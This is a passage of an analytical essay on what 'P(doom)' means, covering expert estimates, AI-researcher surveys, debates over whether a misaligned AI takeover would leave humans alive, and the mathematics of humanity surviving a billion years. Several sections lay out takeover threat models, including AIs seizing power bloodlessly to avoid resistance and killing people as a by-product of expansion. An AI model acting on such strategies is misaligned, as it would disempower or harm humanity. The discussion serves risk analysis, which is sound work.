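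MacAskill's best-known figure is close to this one but covers only misaligned AI takeover. In *What We Owe the Future* he put the chance of that at "around 3 percent this century", according to *My take on What We Owe the Future*, which argues that he underestimated the risk. He has since described the risk of takeover as high but not extremely high, and gave 1 to 40 percent as an example.

Many people first saw such numbers in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. Axios put Hubinger's new estimate next to older ones from better-known people.

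| Who | Estimate | What it covers | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "The risk" | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |

Only Hubinger's entry has both a definite outcome and a date. Amodei's is the highest, but he isn't necessarily the most worried about extinction, since a very bad future could be a dictatorship or a terrible pandemic. If he thought half of the very bad futures would leave survivors, his figure for extinction would be 12.5 percent, in the same range as the others.

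The probability attributed to Hinton also varies by source. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50 percent. It takes the figure from a Wikipedia list, which it describes as estimates of human extinction, but its footnote quotes Wikipedia as defining P(doom) by "existentially catastrophic outcomes". Someone who gave a probability for existential catastrophe could easily be reported as having given one for extinction.

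### What surveys have asked

The largest body of evidence on what AI researchers think has the same problem, though its organisers worded their questions carefully. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. The researchers first asked how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, with "extremely bad" as one option. Respondents who chose it might have had milder disasters in mind, so the researchers also asked about specific outcomes. The main question was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." Two other groups of respondents got variants of this question.

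| What causes extinction or disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more, depending on the version.

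The second row is strange. If people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused it, so the second event can't be more probable than the first. Yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, but with hundreds in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Mentioning loss of control probably made people think of a specific scenario, which made the outcome easier to imagine. Such a large effect from a few words of explanation is a reason to be cautious about small differences between surveys.

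Every version of the question joins extinction and disempowerment with an "or". Someone who answered 10 percent might have meant 9 percent for extinction and 1 percent for disempowerment, or the reverse, and the survey can't distinguish these answers. But its results appear under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and the table's caption also mentions only extinction. Journalists who reported that researchers see a 5 percent chance of extinction were following the paper's labels.

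Smaller and newer surveys have mostly kept the "or" in the question, and they report higher probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University before an event on AI risk, using a version of the main question. The median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent band, and the mean was 50.5 percent. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, and the organisers had also added a note to the question about AI development going on "unimpeded". In February 2026, 59 people who lead or advise organisations working on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5 to 95 percent. One critic complained that the survey's organisers had invited mainly people from a single intellectual circle.

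Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another group, in which three-quarters gave "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, a probability above 10 percent. It describes the group as roughly "junior AI professionals" of a kind common in AI safety. None of these groups represents AI researchers in general, so the higher numbers don't show that researchers have become more pessimistic since 2023. They may well have, given how far AI has come, but finding out would take a new round of the large survey.

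In a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can, 21 readers chose the mildest future they would still call doom from a list ordered from worst to mildest. The list included an AI that keeps a thousand people alive in a space station forever, one that freezes humans while it overheats the Earth and thaws them out afterwards, and one that takes control without bloodshed, stops humans from settling space and makes them much better off. About 80 percent of the readers did not count disempowerment as doom.

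The poll is weak evidence about anyone else. Even if the 21 respondents had been a random sample of the forum's readers, the true share could be from about 60 to 92 percent, and they were volunteers, a few of whom probably came from LessWrong. The scale also ranked outcomes by badness in an order that some readers disputed. But the poll does show that people in the same small community who use the word all the time disagree about which outcomes it covers. One respondent gave 15 percent to AI causing mass deaths and 60 percent to AI disempowering humanity without mass deaths. That person's P(doom) is 15 percent by the majority's definition and 75 percent by their own.

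### Would a takeover leave survivors?

The main factual question behind these gaps is what AIs would do with people after taking over. Write T for an AI takeover. Then

P(extinction) = P(T) × P(extinction if T) + P(extinction without T).

Someone who is sure that an AI takeover would kill everyone can treat the probabilities of takeover and extinction as nearly equal. If a takeover would usually leave survivors, defining existential risk as extinction gives a much lower probability than defining it as humans losing control.

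In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. In notes he described as speculative and low-effort, he guessed that the takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average, with a 25 percent chance of literal extinction. He considered three ways people could die.

Greenblatt thought the biggest danger was that AIs would kill people as a by-product of industry. Machines that expand as fast as they can would eventually boil the oceans or use up the land, and if they didn't care about humans at all, everyone would die. But they could avoid this by building shelters and moving people into them, which he thought would probably delay them by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Over the whole future, that delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources within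 reach. He put the chance that AIs would have at least this much reason to keep people alive at about 85 percent. They might care about humans slightly, or they might expect something in return from others who do, such as aliens they meet later. He then allowed a 15 to 20 percent chance that such a small motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were in too much of a hurry. He concluded that industry would kill a large share of humanity in about 25 percent of takeovers, and everyone in about 15 percent.

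AIs might also kill people to win the struggle for power. If humanity survived the industrial expansion, Greenblatt expected this struggle to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Some AIs might also want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to death, which he thought would add about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction. These three causes add up to 15 + 5 + 4 = 24 percent, or about a quarter. In the other three-quarters of takeovers, he expected about 35 percent of people to die, so expected deaths overall are 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of humanity.

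The result depends heavily on the 85 percent chance that AIs would have some reason to spare people. If that chance were only 50 percent and everything else stayed the same, industry would kill a large share of humanity in more than half of takeovers. Nobody has measured this chance, and no current experiment could settle what a superintelligence would care about.

Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, has said he mostly agrees with Greenblatt's analysis and puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. Multiplying that by a quarter gives roughly a 9 percent chance of extinction by takeover. Someone who accepted his estimate but thought that a takeover would always kill everyone would put the chance of extinction by takeover at about 35 percent.

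#### Cheap, but is it worth paying for?

Greenblatt's argument about the resources needed to keep humanity alive resembles Nesov's, which is that AIs that cared even slightly about humanity would find preserving it trivial. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs would still have a reason not to give up even a small amount of resources. A participant in the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* recalled Yudkowsky's analogy. If AIs surrounded the sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap to light the Earth would use up the same share of their wealth as a few dollars is of a billionaire's, yet billionaires don't give you a few dollars just because they can afford it. The arithmetic is about right, since the Earth catches a little less than half a billionth of the sun's light, and the same share of a ten-billion-dollar fortune is about five dollars.

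Others in the discussion pointed out that billionaires do give money away. A billionaire can't give five dollars to everyone who would like it, but humanity is a single, conspicuous case, and people spend real money on endangered species that are of no use to them. The analogy does correctly imply that having to give up very little isn't in itself a reason to give. Nesov and Greenblatt accept this, since both assume that the AIs have some reason to care about humans, so the dispute is over whether training would give them such a reason.

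The kind of caring also matters. A critic of Greenblatt's notes compared it to a taste for fruit. Somebody who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that liked humans a little might also always prefer to use their matter for something it liked more. Greenblatt answered that he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much that billionth could buy. Humans have this attitude towards some things. Few people would kill everyone on a small inhabited planet to get slightly richer, even if they could think of a better use for the planet.

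Soares, replying to Greenblatt, doubted that an AI's weak preference about humans would stay directed at the humans who now exist. An AI that likes people might like some altered version of them better. This seems to me the strongest objection, because an AI's interest in humans would be an accident of training and could easily be satisfied by something no longer recognisably us. Greenblatt thinks that respect for what existing beings want is fairly natural for a mind. Both are extrapolating from humans, the only example we have.

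Greenblatt had noted that human coups usually kill few people. Critics also objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, while AIs would not need one. He answered that rulers who live off oil or minerals don't need many of their citizens either, yet their coups are often fairly bloodless. Killing people also provokes resistance, so an AI that can gain power slowly may do better by hurting nobody until it has won. By then it would no longer need to kill anyone for its own safety. This argument is weaker if several AIs are competing, since one of them might gain from a pandemic even if the others would not.

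#### Who would count as a survivor

The ways of preserving humanity that take the fewest resources might not preserve anyone now alive. In the discussion with Nesov, he allowed that a superintelligence sufficiently unwilling to spend resources on humans could let everyone die and restart the species later from genetic data and the contents of the internet. He wrote that this "kills the presently living humans" but saves the future of humanity. An AI could also scan people's brains and keep the copies, running or switched off. Greenblatt counts such copying as death if the person had not consented and would not accept it on reflection, and he counts humanity as extinct only if everyone is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. Another suggestion is that AIs might make backups of humans and sell them to aliens, though Soares expects most ways of doing this to involve a step that most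 people would call death. A broader definition of survival lowers the chance of extinction even when the forecast of events stays the same.

Greenblatt and Soares both think that misaligned AIs in control would make the future far worse than it could have been, and Soares expects humans to be, at best, something like zoo animals. Depending on who is right about survivors, the probability of extinction could be anywhere from a quarter of P(T) to nearly all of it, while the probability of existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's sense, would stay about the same. Greenblatt doesn't think that moderate disagreements about survivors should change what people do. That is true for someone who already treats a takeover as a catastrophe, but the disagreement could change the size of the problem nearly fourfold for someone who counts only extinction.

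### What one word can hide

Suppose there are a hundred equally likely futures. In 20 of them AIs kill everyone, in 72 they leave humanity one solar system, and in 8 humanity flourishes and keeps most of what it could have had. The risk of extinction is then 20 percent, and the risk of existential catastrophe is 92 percent if distant galaxies matter as much as Nesov thinks. Nesov gives a similar case, in which a P(doom) of 20 percent is compatible with a 90 to 98 percent chance of existential catastrophe.

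A second person might also expect extinction in 20 futures but a flourishing humanity in the other 80. If both people use "doom" to mean extinction, both will say "20 percent" and seem to agree, even though they disagree about 72 of the 100 futures.

Two people who expect the same outcome can just as easily give different probabilities. A commenter under *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagined two people who both think that AIs will very probably disempower humanity but probably won't kill everyone. One gives a P(doom) of 90 percent, meaning disempowerment. The other, meaning death, says 5 percent and adds that AI is worth the risk. The first wrongly concludes that the second expects humans to stay in charge, when the second expects them to lose power and accepts that. They may then argue about whether AIs would kill people, on which they agree, without discussing whether it is acceptable to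 give up control.

Ambiguity can make a weak position easier to hold, even when nobody is being dishonest. Nesov worries that people may use a low probability of extreme disaster, which is defensible, in place of a low probability of losing most of the future, which he thinks nobody can defend. He mentions Ben Mann of Anthropic, who said in an interview that his "x-risk" was between 0 and 10 percent. That estimate is ordinary if Mann meant extinction, but much more unusual if he meant Bostrom's broader concept. The ambiguity can also help pessimists, who may give a very high P(doom) and let listeners think of mass death when much of the probability comes from milder outcomes.

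*Taboo p(doom)* points out that the difference matters in practice. Two people may give the same probability when one fears that AIs will take humans apart for their atoms and the other fears that humans will slowly lose power while living very good lives. These outcomes would probably call for different remedies. Stored vaccines and sealed shelters might help a little against the first but not the second. Nesov's proposed thousand-year delay would make sense as a response to the second even to someone certain that AIs would never hurt anyone.

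### Asking about named outcomes instead

In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (January 2024), Isaac King proposes giving up the term. He notes that people use it with different outcomes, timeframes and assumptions in mind. One person may mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, another within two centuries, and a third the chance that we die soon after somebody builds a superintelligence. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman uses the term for AI killing us at any time in the indefinite future, and other people include nuclear war and climate change. King also thinks the term has become a sign of group membership, which invites outsiders to dismiss everyone who uses it. He would name the exact event when talking to people who are used to probabilities, and otherwise leave out numbers and say that companies are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology.

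The best defence of P(doom) is that even a crude question can separate people whose views differ widely. Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, concedes that arguing over 30 or 70 percent would be pointless, but says that more than a third of his guests either reject the question or answer below 10 or above 90 percent. He recalls that a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer to him once Tegmark had given a figure over 90 percent and Ball one under 0.1 percent. No plausible difference in definition would explain a gap that large. But such cases are the exception, and a person who says 0.1 percent might still expect a mild form of disempowerment.

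*In partial defence of p(doom)* similarly argues that someone's answer reveals how familiar they are with the subject and lets others ask "why?". But the question it defends is how likely AI is to kill everyone, which already names an outcome, so King could accept the argument. A participant in *Yudkowsky on Don't use p(doom)* reaches nearly the same position while criticising P(doom), mainly because the term might mean takeover, extinction or the loss of all value. They argue that anyone who works on preventing takeovers still needs at least a rough probability of takeover, and needs to know how it changes if, say, the leading company is responsible and has a three-year lead.

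The proposal helps only if named outcomes are clearer. "Every human is dead" is clearer, except when people have been frozen or copied. "AI takeover" needs a definition, and reasonable definitions differ. Greenblatt's leaves out AIs that get rich through honest trade, so on his definition humans could sell the AIs nearly everything without any takeover. "Permanent disempowerment" is even harder to define. Several of the 59 specialists who answered the survey in February 2026 added notes on how they had read it. One didn't count a future in which human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even if no present-day humans were around. Another counted only futures in which few or none of our values survived. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives today. The survey's median of 25 percent therefore combines answers to several different questions, although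 the organisers had named the outcome.

Nesov proposes to define disempowerment by what people end up with. Humanity would count as disempowered unless individual humans eventually get at least a star each, or as much computing power as a star could supply, for far longer than trillions of years. This definition is usefully specific, and it doesn't depend on whether the AIs took over by force or by contract. But it measures wealth, so it would count a free and contented humanity as disempowered if it had chosen to live with less.

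A more useful set of questions would follow the order of events, as Christiano's did:

- How likely are AIs to gain power over humanity that humans can't take back?
- If they do, how likely is it that everyone dies, and by when?
- If they don't, how likely is it that a small group of humans uses AI to rule for good?
- In each case where people survive, what can they still decide, and what share of the reachable resources do they have?

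Anyone who gives a probability should also give a date and state whether the figure allows for people's efforts to prevent the outcome. They might also say whether it reflects only their own reading of the arguments or takes other people's views into account. One writer who dislikes P(doom) says that his is 100 percent on his own reading, because he can't tell a convincing story in which superintelligence goes well, but a good deal lower once he allows for other people's views.

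Readers can combine separate estimates to get the probability of whatever they consider a catastrophe. Christiano's table lets them find a figure for mass death, takeover or a ruined future, but the 46 percent figure alone can't be broken down this way. For a headline or casual conversation, the single question "how likely is AI to kill everyone?" is usually enough.

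## Why it is hard to argue that humans will or will not survive a billion years

Most forecasts about AI cover a few decades or, at most, a century, but some definitions of existential catastrophe commit people to claims about a far longer period. Suppose an existential catastrophe is the loss of a future that could have lasted as long as Earth stays habitable, about another billion years. Then anyone who says that no such catastrophe will ever happen is predicting that humanity will survive for about a billion years. Few people who dismiss existential risk from AI mean to predict that.

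They could reply that they only meant that AI would not be the cause. This claim is much weaker, and both extreme optimists and extreme pessimists could use it to deny the risk from AI. Somebody who expects nuclear war to kill everyone within a thousand years could consistently say that AI will not deprive humanity of a billion-year future, because humanity was never going to have one.

### Where the billion years come from

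The billion-year figure goes back to Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent of people. His reason was that Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. He compared the whole possible history of civilisation to a day, of which everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

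Bostrom quoted this passage in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* and used it to estimate how many lives the future could hold. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, 10¹⁶ people could live. He considered this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With those included, his lower bound was 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

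Neither philosopher predicted that humanity would last a billion years. Parfit's figure is roughly how long people could stay on Earth before the sun makes it too hot. But it is easy to confuse what humanity could do with what it will do, and Bostrom's paper words its definition of existential risk in two ways that differ on this point. One refers to the destruction of humanity's potential, the other to a "permanent and drastic failure" to realise it. A gifted pianist who never practises fails to realise her potential, though nothing has destroyed it. On the second wording, humanity avoids an existential catastrophe only if it goes on to have the good future it could have had.

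It is less clear how long that future must be. In Bostrom's classification, extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, which humanity might reach in a few thousand years. The billion years are part of his estimate of how much there is to lose.

### What a constant risk implies

A billion years is ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is r and never changes, the chance of surviving all of them is

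(1 − r)ⁿ, where n = 10,000,000.

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving a billion years | Average time until extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | Practically zero | 1 million years |
| 1 in a million | 0.005% | 100 million years |
| 1 in 14 million | About 50% | 1.4 billion years |
| 1 in 100 million | 90% | 10 billion years |

Even a risk of 1 in a million per century would leave humanity with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a billion years. For a 50 percent chance, the risk would have to be about 1 in 14 million per century. Many of the people whose estimates Bostrom cites put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 percent.

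The last column shows why asking whether humanity will survive a billion years can mislead. At a risk of 1 in a million per century, humanity almost certainly won't last that long, but it still lasts 100 million years on average and gets about a tenth of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. A person can therefore be nearly sure that humanity won't reach the end of Earth's habitable period and still think an enormous future is at stake.

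### When the risk can fall

There is no good reason to assume that the risk is constant. The invention of nuclear weapons added a new risk, and future inventions could raise the total or lower it. Very long survival depends on whether the risk falls, and how fast.

Suppose the risk of human extinction is 20 percent this century and halves every century after that. Humanity then has about a 65 percent chance of surviving a billion years, and almost the same chance of surviving any longer period, because nearly all the risk comes in the first few centuries. Now suppose the risk falls more slowly, so that each century's risk is 20 percent divided by the number of that century: 10 percent in the second, about 6.7 percent in the third, 5 percent in the fourth, and so on. The risk still approaches zero, but the chance of surviving a billion years is only about 3 percent.

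Nobody knows which pattern is right, and this uncertainty matters more than the details of either. Say that someone gives a 10 percent chance to the following hopeful story: the risk is 20 percent in each of the next two centuries and then drops to practically nothing. The other 90 percent goes to a story in which the risk never falls below 1 in 1,000 per century. Humanity's chance of lasting a billion years is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent in the hopeful story and practically zero in the other, so overall it is

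0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0 = 6.4 percent.

Making the gloomy story a hundred times safer would not visibly change this answer. Doubling the credence in the hopeful story would double it.

Suppose someone thinks the long-run risk per century is either zero or 1 in 1,000, and gives each an even chance. They should put the chance of surviving ten million centuries at 50 percent, because survival is certain if the risk is zero and practically impossible if it is 1 in 1,000. Averaging the two risks to 1 in 2,000 and then compounding gives practically zero. That is a mistake because whichever risk is the true one applies in every century.

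Beckstead's rough estimate of the expected length of humanity's future also comes almost entirely from a case that his figures make very unlikely. According to Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, he assumed at least a 1 percent chance that humanity survives another billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 percent chance that it survives for 100 trillion. Multiplying these minimum figures gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 trillion years, which alone adds ten billion years to the expected length.

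### The time of perils

The "time of perils" hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will soon become very low. It is often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations suddenly acquire world-altering technology, and that some learn to limit its use while others perish. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who believe both that present risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value need this hypothesis, but have not given good reasons to believe it.

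He begins with a model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the risk never changes. In this model, halving this century's risk is worth half of v, however large the risk is, because a higher risk leaves more to reduce but makes the expected future proportionally shorter. If the risk is 20 percent, halving it adds 10 percentage points to humanity's chance of surviving the century, and survival brings an expected five centuries' worth of value, counting this one. If the risk is 2 percent, halving it adds only 1 percentage point, but survival brings an expected fifty centuries' worth.

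A time of perils, in which risk is high now but falls later, would give us reason to expect a long future if we survive it. Thorstad calculates the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
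| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The period of danger must be short as well as followed by safety. Thorstad compares someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

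Even the lowest risk in this table, 1 in 10,000 per century, is far too high for humanity to be likely to survive a billion years, since at that rate it would last a million years on average. For even odds of surviving a billion years, a risk of 20 percent per century would have to fall by a factor of almost three million.

Bostrom's best-known calculation also depends on whether a reduction applies to the risk in one century or to the total over all of them. He reasoned that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives (10¹⁶ lives divided by 10⁸). This is correct if the reduction applies to the total risk over the billion years. If it applies only to this century, and every later century carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, survivors can expect about 1,000 centuries with a billion lives in each, and the same reduction is worth 10,000 lives.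 According to an online summary, Thorstad argues in another paper that leading models inflate by many orders of magnitude the value of reducing existential risk, because they neglect relevant parameters.

#### Reasons to expect a fall

People who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. But later technology will be more powerful, so their reasoning seems to imply that the risk will rise. To avoid that conclusion, they have to explain why humanity will learn to manage dangers faster than it creates them.

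Sagan and Ord argue that the risk will fall as humanity grows wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who will grow in patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that they say little about why this should happen or how far it would lower the risk. For example, a country with 5 percent of the world's people has a reason to protect those people, and a united world would have a reason to protect twenty times as many. Even if that cut the risk twentyfold, from 20 percent per century to 1 percent, humanity would still last only about 10,000 years on average.

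Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed argument, using an economic model in which consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying, so it becomes rational to spend more and more on safety. Under some conditions, the risk falls towards zero fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of lasting billions of years. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the largest risks come from technology, not consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it, which is why Ord thinks developing one would be a bad idea. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend their money optimally, but each country would prefer to let the others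 pay for everyone's safety.

These are good objections to confidence that the risk will fall, but they give much less support to confidence that it won't. A person who gives humanity no more than a 0.005 percent chance of lasting a billion years must be roughly 99.99 percent sure, at least, that nothing will ever make it safe. Gaps in two or three hopeful arguments cannot justify that much certainty. Someone persuaded by Thorstad might reasonably lower their credence in lasting safety from 50 percent to 5, which would still leave the chance of survival far above 0.005 percent.

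#### Settling other worlds

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer", and that dealing with one risk after another won't be enough. Spreading to other planets and stars is the obvious candidate for one. Suppose there are ten settlements, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of dying out in any century. The chance that all ten die out in the same century is 1 in 10 billion. If the survivors always resettle the empty worlds, humanity as a whole has about a 99.9 percent chance of lasting a billion years.

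This argument depends on the risks to each settlement being independent. If a single cause has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying all ten settlements in a given century, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000, and adding more settlements doesn't help. Distance protects people from asteroids, and probably from most pandemics, but a hostile superintelligence could follow them. Some settlements might cut off all communication with the others to protect themselves, which would make their fates more independent but would also make life considerably worse for the people who live there.

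### What the past can show

Humanity's long survival is evidence about the dangers it has faced all along. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones. If the yearly risk is μ, a species has an e^(−μt) chance of lasting t years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, they get a probable limit of 1 in 870,000 per year.

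These results are reassuring about the next century. At 1 in 870,000 per year, the natural risk over a hundred years would be about 1 in 8,700. But a 50% chance of lasting a billion years requires an annual risk of about 1 in 1.4 billion. The tightest of the three limits is more than 1,600 times too loose to show that the risk is that low, and the most certain one is about 100,000 times too loose.

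Studying humanity's survival record more closely wouldn't settle whether it will last another billion years. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in a million, humanity would have had an 82 percent chance of lasting 200,000 years. If it were 1 in a billion, the chance would have been over 99.9 percent. The record is therefore only slight evidence for the lower risk. Yet surviving a billion more years would be practically impossible at the higher risk, while at the lower risk humanity would have a better than one in three chance.

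The record could be biased, because only a species that survived long enough to study its own past could examine it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this effect. If intelligent observers arise by chance, those in a very dangerous world would mostly have arisen early and would look back on a short history, so a long history is still evidence of safety. In the simplest model, the bias loosens the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias is serious only if science could not have developed much sooner than it did, which they find implausible.

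Evidence from other species points in the same direction as the limits, but it doesn't settle whether humans will survive a billion years either. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect for mammals range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and even the lowest rate would mean an average of 23 extinctions in a billion years. Mass extinctions, including smaller ones, have happened about once every 30 million years, a rate that would produce more than thirty in a billion years. A technological species might survive all of them, but the fossil record doesn't show whether it would, because no earlier species had telescopes or underground farms.

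The limits also exclude dangers people have created. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Even if only one in a thousand nuclear wars would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the loosest of the three limits.

#### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age alone. His 1993 paper in the journal *Nature* assumes that there is nothing special about the moment at which somebody observes the thing, so that this moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in its lifetime. If it has already lasted for a time t, the chance that it will last for at least a further time y is then

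t ÷ (t + y).

Gott had seen the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The formula gives it a 25 percent chance of standing for another 24 years, and it fell after 20. For humanity, with about 300,000 years behind it, the chance of another billion is

300,000 ÷ 1,000,300,000 = 0.03 percent.

The formula is attractive because it needs no theory of what might kill us, but its answer depends heavily on whether "we" means our genus, literate civilisation or life on Earth. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, which gives it a 0.2 percent chance of lasting another billion years. Writing is about 5,000 years old, which gives literate civilisation a 0.0005 percent chance. Life on Earth is perhaps 3.7 billion years old, which gives it a 79 percent chance.

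The assumption that the present is an ordinary moment is also doubtful. By Gott's formula, a woman of 100 has an even chance of reaching 200. We can reject this because we know how people age. We know much less about how civilisations end, but humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries and have had the means to destroy themselves for less than one. They may also soon be able to live beyond Earth. The present therefore looks unusual in ways that could make humanity's remaining time much shorter or much longer.

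The formula also depends on an unstated assumption about extinction rates. It follows exactly from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' basic model if one adds that, before looking at the record, every constant annual rate was equally likely. This nearly rules out a very long future from the start, because it gives the range from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 a million times as much initial probability as all the rates below 1 in a billion put together. If one instead treats every tenfold range as equally likely, from 1 in 10,000 per year down to 1 in a trillion, the same 300,000 years of survival give about a 44 percent chance of surviving another billion. If the range stops at 1 in 10 billion, the chance is 19 percent. Nearly all of the difference between the formula's 0.03 percent and 44 percent comes from the initial assumption about rates.

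### How AI pulls both ways

Thorstad mentions one more argument for a time of perils but sets it aside as too complicated for his paper. The argument is that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk. This is probably the most important argument for anyone interested in AI, since the technology many people fear most could also make survival for a billion years possible.

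Some danger will remain as long as people keep making discoveries. The physicist Michael Nielsen imagines asking an all-knowing oracle for a "recipe for ruin", meaning simple instructions with which a bright teenager could destroy the world in a month for $10,000. Nobody knows whether the laws of nature allow such a recipe. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) fears that they do and that a superintelligence could soon find one. The worry is greater over a billion years, because a civilisation that never stops doing science might eventually find every such recipe. To survive, it would need either laws of nature that allow no such recipe or a way to stop people from ever using one.

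No human institution has come close to that. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AI could. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever human minds can, would make it possible to preserve a set of goals exactly and pursue them for millions and plausibly trillions of years. An AI that enforces a constitution could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places and reload the original to check that its goals haven't drifted. *Beyond Existential Risk* builds on their work.

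Suppose an AI keeps 100 copies of its constitution, and each has a 1 percent chance of being damaged in a given year, independently of the rest. Once a year, the AI compares the copies and repairs any that differ from the majority. The chance that more than half are damaged in the same year is far below 1 in 10⁷⁰, so random damage would be very unlikely to corrupt the constitution, even over a billion years. But just as settlements can share a danger, all the copies would share any mistake in the original, such as a loophole.

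Lock-in could also begin with temporary power. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a dictator who is secure for only ten years, uses them to find ways of staying in power for twenty more, and gets AGI in that time. A regime that would otherwise have lasted one lifetime could then last indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi think that some kind of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

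#### Threats between the stars

If the order spreads through space, how long it lasts depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage there. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to expect that a group could hold a star system even against a much richer enemy. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances and hit precise targets from light years away, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy what the attackers wanted.

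*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) takes the opposite view, because some dangers might spread from star to star by themselves. Self-copying machines could attack every inhabited system they reach. "Strange matter", a hypothetical form of matter, might convert ordinary matter on contact. In vacuum decay, also hypothetical, empty space would collapse into a more stable state, and the collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If any of these disasters is possible, a galaxy full of independent societies would have many chances to start it, and it would need to happen only once. With a billion settled star systems, a 50% chance of lasting a billion years would require each system's chance of causing such a disaster to stay below about 1 in 14 million billion per century.

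Settling space may protect people from local disasters while multiplying the chances of one that affects everyone. JordanStone concludes that a galactic civilisation would need an extremely effective and widespread government. Only AI seems a plausible way to run it, so guarding against such a disaster would mean accepting much of the risk from AI.

A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replied that civilisations could defend themselves against most of these threats, such as hostile probes, and that the rest rely on shaky physics. Another commenter argued that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could permanently reduce the risk of extinction to zero. The probes could escape a slower enemy, but a collapse that spreads at the speed of light would eventually catch them unless the expansion of the universe had already carried them out of reach.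 The same commenter expected our group of galaxies to become isolated in that way only after 100 to 150 billion years.

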